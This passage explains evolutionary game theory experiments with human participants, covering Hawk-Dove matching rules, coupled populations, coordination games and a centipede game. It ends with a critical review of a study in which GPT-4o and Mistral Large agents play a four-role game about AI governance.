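The results so far rest on assumptions about how agents adapt, some of which researchers have tested by having people, and recently language models, play the games. Most of these experiments concern the matching rule. According to the theory, Hawk-Dove players with identical payoffs should form a single mixture if they all meet each other, and specialise if they meet only members of another group.

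### One population or two

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, ran eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with 10. When two Hawks met, each earned 0, and when two Doves met, each earned 9. When a Hawk met a Dove, the Hawk earned 15 and the Dove 3. These are the payoffs from the earlier example with a territory worth 4 and a fight costing 6, multiplied by 3 and then increased by 3, so the mixed equilibrium is still two thirds Hawks.

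Each session had 20 periods of 120 seconds. Participants knew the actions only as A and B, could switch at any moment, and continuously earned the average payoff against all their current opponents. In ten periods, everyone in the session played against everyone else, and in the other ten, participants were split into two groups and played only against the other group. Nobody told them which rule applied, and the screen didn't make it obvious.

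The table compares the predictions with estimates for the end of a period. Efficiency is total earnings as a percentage of the maximum possible. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is zero when everyone earns the same.

| | One population: predicted | One population: observed | Two populations: predicted | Two populations: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Hawks | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
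| Gap between the groups' Hawk shares | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Efficiency | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

The 21-point gap predicted for a single population is due to chance. If every member of two groups of six plays Hawk with probability 2/3, the groups' shares of Hawk play differ by that much on average.

In the Hawk-Dove game, a single population reached the mixed equilibrium within seconds and stayed near it. Two populations moved far apart, and the gap was still growing after two minutes, but they hadn't reached the pure equilibrium, in which one group plays only Hawk and the other only Dove. On average, about one member of the more hawkish group deviated from that equilibrium, compared with one or two members of the other group. Doves have less reason to conform, because a Dove who switches at the pure equilibrium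 loses 3, while a Hawk who switches loses 6.

The continuous format probably helped play reach the predicted pure equilibrium. Oprea and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Friedman in which participants played each game for only 10 to 16 rounds. In two-population Hawk-Dove, play came within one player of the predicted pure equilibrium in 14 percent of cases and stayed within two players of the mixed equilibrium in 81 percent.

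These results support a broad class of models rather than the replicator equation in particular, because any process in which the action with the higher payoff spreads has the same stable equilibria in this game. Under the replicator equation, the group that starts with more Hawks always becomes the Hawks. In the broader class, this is guaranteed only if one group starts with more than two thirds Hawks and the other with less.

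The software assigned random starting actions in every period so that these predictions could be compared. In 39 of the two-population periods, the groups started with shares of Hawks on opposite sides of two thirds. The group that had become the Hawks in the previous period did so again in 17 of the 19 periods where the start favoured it, but in only 9 of the 20 where the start favoured the other group. In another 19 periods, the groups started with different shares of Hawks but on the same side of two thirds. The previous Hawks then became the Hawks again 16 times, and it made no detectable difference which group had started with more Hawks.

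The experiment therefore doesn't confirm the replicator equation's more specific prediction. The previous outcome may have tended to repeat because players remembered it, or because one group had more aggressive members, since the groups stayed the same throughout a session.

### Varying how often the groups meet

Benndorf and colleagues used the same payoffs to study coupled matching, in which encounters with the other group have weight κ. Their 144 participants played in six sessions, each with two groups of 12. Every session covered six values of κ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, for 210 seconds each. The order varied, and the software formed new groups each time. Participants saw one payoff table for encounters within their group and another for encounters with the other group, but made a single choice for both.

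As derived earlier, the groups should behave alike if κ is below 1/2 and separate completely if it is above 2/3. At κ = 0.6, one group should be all Hawks and the other 1/6 Hawks. The table shows the gap between the groups' Hawk shares during the last 60 seconds. The last column allows for mistakes, as explained below.

| κ | Predicted gap | Observed gap in the six sessions | Predicted gap with mistakes |
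|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 0 | 0 to 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.13 to 0.65, average 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.45 to 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1 | average 0.93 | 1.00 |

At κ = 0.6, the groups clearly separated in only three of the six sessions, with gaps of 0.31, 0.37 and 0.65. In the other three, the gap was around 0.15, hardly more than at lower values of κ. At 0.8, the groups separated in every session, although the gap in one session was only 0.45. The increases from κ = 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.6 to 0.8 each have a p-value of 0.031, the lowest this test can give with six sessions.

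Martínez Martínez explains the late separation with perturbed best responses, an established model of noisy choice that he and Benndorf applied to these data. In this model, a participant who reconsiders follows the softmax rule, using current payoffs in place of learned estimates and an exploration rate of T = 1/λ. A higher λ means fewer mistakes. Mistakes pull each group towards an even split, which lowers the share of Hawks below two thirds when the groups behave alike. This pull also makes separation harder, so the groups separate only once κ exceeds 1/2 by some margin.

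The value of λ that best fits all the data is 2.51, which corresponds to an exploration rate of about 0.4. With this value, the model predicts that separation begins at κ ≈ 0.596 and that the gap at κ = 0.6 is 0.28, almost exactly the observed average.

The same λ fits less well for κ of 0.4 or less, where it predicts 64 percent Hawks but participants played Hawk 58 percent of the time. A λ low enough to produce 58 percent would prevent any separation, even at κ = 1. Mistakes of this kind also can't explain why Oprea and colleagues observed 69 percent Hawks in a single population with the same payoffs.

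Some deviations were probably deliberate. At κ = 1, a λ of 2.51 implies that fewer than one in a thousand members of the dovish group play Hawk, but in several sessions almost 20 percent did. Benndorf and colleagues suggest that these participants were trying to push play towards the other equilibrium, where their own group would be the Hawks and earn far more. At κ = 0.8, the two groups traded places as the more hawkish one several times in some sessions.

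Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) then tested 48 variants of coupled games. Their theory divides symmetric games with two actions into ten regions with different sets of stable states, including hybrid states in which one group mixes and the other uses a single action. The observations largely agreed with the theory, but play settled further from the predicted state when that state's eigenvalues were small in absolute value. Populations return to such states slowly, so repeated mistakes can keep them away.

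The earlier experiment shows a similar pattern at the values of κ where the groups are predicted to separate. With its payoffs, the weaker eigenvalue of the predicted state is −0.5 at κ = 0.6, −1.2 at κ = 0.8 and −3 at κ = 1. The observed gaps came closer to the prediction as κ increased.

### Groups that want different things

Participants in both Hawk-Dove experiments shared one payoff table, so the results show how matching affects behaviour but not how different payoff functions do. In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, Lim and Neary (2016) gave two groups opposed preferences over conventions. In their first game, 11 people in group 1 and nine in group 2 chose between A and B for 200 rounds. Each person's payoff was the average from playing all 19 others, as under aggregate matching.

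| Payoff when both use | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Group 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

People who chose different actions earned nothing from each other. Group 1 therefore does better with A if more than 43 percent of its opponents use A, while for group 2 the threshold is 67 percent. The game has three strict equilibria: everyone uses A, everyone uses B, or each group uses its favourite. In the third, members of group 1 earn 0.30 and members of group 2 earn 0.28. Both groups would earn more if everyone used the same action, even the other group's favourite. Average play in the first round was nevertheless close to this third equilibrium.

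Three people switching in the same direction would upset it. If eight of the 20 choose A, everyone does better with B, and if 14 choose A, everyone does better with A.

Across all the games in the experiment, more than 92 percent of choices were best replies to what the others had done in the previous round, so on average fewer than two of the 20 people deviated per round. This supports the assumption that people respond to their own group's payoffs, but it suggests that they make best replies rather than copy others. The strict equilibria are the same under both rules, although the basins of attraction can differ.

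How often people deviated depended on the payoff of the best reply, but not on the payoff of the deviation. This doesn't fit the usual models of error. Under a constant error rate, neither payoff would matter, and under the softmax rule, only the difference between them would. The frequency of deviations also depended on the group and fell over time, whereas with a fixed exploration rate they would continue indefinitely. In surveys after the experiment, some participants said they had deviated to signal that they were unhappy with the current state.

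When interests conflict more directly, whether play settles can depend on how strong the incentive to coordinate is. *Coordination and evolutionary dynamics* (Stephenson, 2018) reports a continuous-time experiment comparing three attacker-defender games with the same equilibrium predictions. Play stayed close to equilibrium when the incentive to coordinate was absent or weak, but was widely dispersed when the incentive was strong. Models that follow the path of play predicted this difference, while conventional stability criteria did not. Participants also frequently switched to actions that earned less, which the replicator equation rules out when a population has only two actions.

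A more recent experiment suggests that the payoffs in the equation may have to include concern for others. Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026, *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*) had pairs of people with fixed roles play a centipede game twice, with a new partner the second time. The players alternate for up to six turns in total. On each turn, a player either takes the larger share of a resource, which ends the game, or passes, which lets the resource grow. If nobody takes, both players get nothing in one version (164 participants) and half each in the other (162 participants). In both versions, two selfish players who reason perfectly would end the game on the first turn.

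Most pairs went further. In the equal-split version, 30 percent of first games ended at the first step, compared with 15 percent of second games. Saponara and colleagues reproduce the main patterns with a replicator equation for the two roles. In their model, strategies are noisy and players give their partner's payoff a weight of 0.1 in the first version and 0.4 in the second version.

This is a fit rather than a test of the equation, because the researchers chose the noise and the weights to match the same data. The weight is also hard to interpret as a stable trait, since it is four times as large in one version as in the other, even though they recruited both sets of participants in the same way. Two games also leave little time for strategies to spread by imitation. A separate task in which participants divided money gives better evidence for the role of concern for others. Pairs whose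 members were more generous in that task tended to continue the centipede game for longer.

### Language models in a game of AI governance

Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, apply the multipopulation replicator equation to four populations with different payoff functions.

| Population | Choice |
|---|---|
| Commentators, such as journalists | investigate before recommending, or recommend without investigating |
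| Users | follow the recommendation, or never adopt the technology |
| Developers | build safe or unsafe AI |
| Regulators | regulate effectively or not |

Each encounter involves one member from each population, so only the 2⁴ = 16 pure states can be asymptotically stable. Balabanova and colleagues calculate the four eigenvalues at each state.

The outcome depends mainly on whether it pays to investigate. An investigation costs c and guarantees a correct recommendation. Without one, the recommendation is wrong with probability p. A commentator earns b for a correct recommendation and loses w for a wrong one. If users follow recommendations, investigating pays when

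p(b + w) > c

In the paper's numerical examples, p is 1/2 and w is 1. If an investigation costs 0.5, any positive b is enough. If it costs 5, b must exceed 9.

The model has two versions, in which commentators investigate either developers or regulators. The table shows the only stable pure state for each version when regulation costs 0.5 and users benefit slightly even from unsafe AI.

| Commentators can investigate | If investigating pays | If it doesn't pay |
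|---|---|---|
| Developers | commentators investigate, users follow, AI is safe, no effective regulation | no investigation, users follow, AI is unsafe, no effective regulation |
| Regulators | commentators investigate, users follow, AI is safe, effective regulation | no investigation, users follow, AI is unsafe, no effective regulation |

When commentators investigate developers, they don't recommend unsafe products, so users don't adopt them. A developer then earns 3.5 by building safe AI and nothing otherwise. Effective regulation would cost the regulator something and bring it no benefit. When commentators investigate regulators instead, users adopt AI only if regulation is effective. Regulators gain 4 from adoption, so regulating effectively is worth its cost of 0.5. Developers face a penalty of 1.5 for building unsafe AI, which exceeds the 0.5 they would save.

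The paper's list of stable states for the first version leaves out the state with safe AI and no effective regulation, although its formulas show that this state is stable. If b is 1 and an investigation costs 0.5, the eigenvalues there are −0.5, −4, −3.5 and −0.5.

Balabanova and colleagues then had two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the game. Four agents running on the same model took the four roles. In the prompt, they described the setting, listed everyone's payoffs for all 16 outcomes and asked the agent to maximise its reward by choosing Option A or Option B.

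In both versions, commentators investigated when the reward for a correct recommendation was high enough. Without that reward, a larger loss from wrong recommendations made them investigate more. Users nearly always followed recommendations. When commentators investigated developers, the developers usually chose safe AI and the regulators never regulated effectively, as the theory predicts.

The language models departed from the predictions when commentators investigated regulators. Regulators still mostly failed to regulate, though Mistral Large regulated slightly more often than GPT-4o. The paper also calls developers "more exploitable" than predicted, apparently meaning that they chose unsafe AI more often.

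The agreement about regulators in the first version is weak evidence. In the one prompt that the paper prints in full, a regulator earns more by not regulating, no matter what the others do. An agent can find this answer by comparing payoffs, without predicting anyone else's behaviour. In the second version, whether regulation pays off can depend on what commentators and users do.

The printed prompt also raises doubts about the reported departures. It sets the cost of regulation at 5, more than the 4 that regulators gain from adoption. If the second version used the same cost, regulators were right not to regulate there too. The prompt also makes unsafe AI slightly harmful to users, whereas the paper explains the users' behaviour by saying that unsafe AI benefits them slightly.

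No agent learned during play, because each game lasted one round, the agents couldn't communicate, and the prompt's record of earlier choices was empty. The experiment therefore tests whether a language model picks the equilibrium action when given a list of payoffs, but not whether populations of such models would move towards the equilibrium. Testing that would require agents to play repeatedly and see the results of earlier choices. The software allows for several rounds and can include past choices in the prompt, but Balabanova and colleagues didn't use these options.
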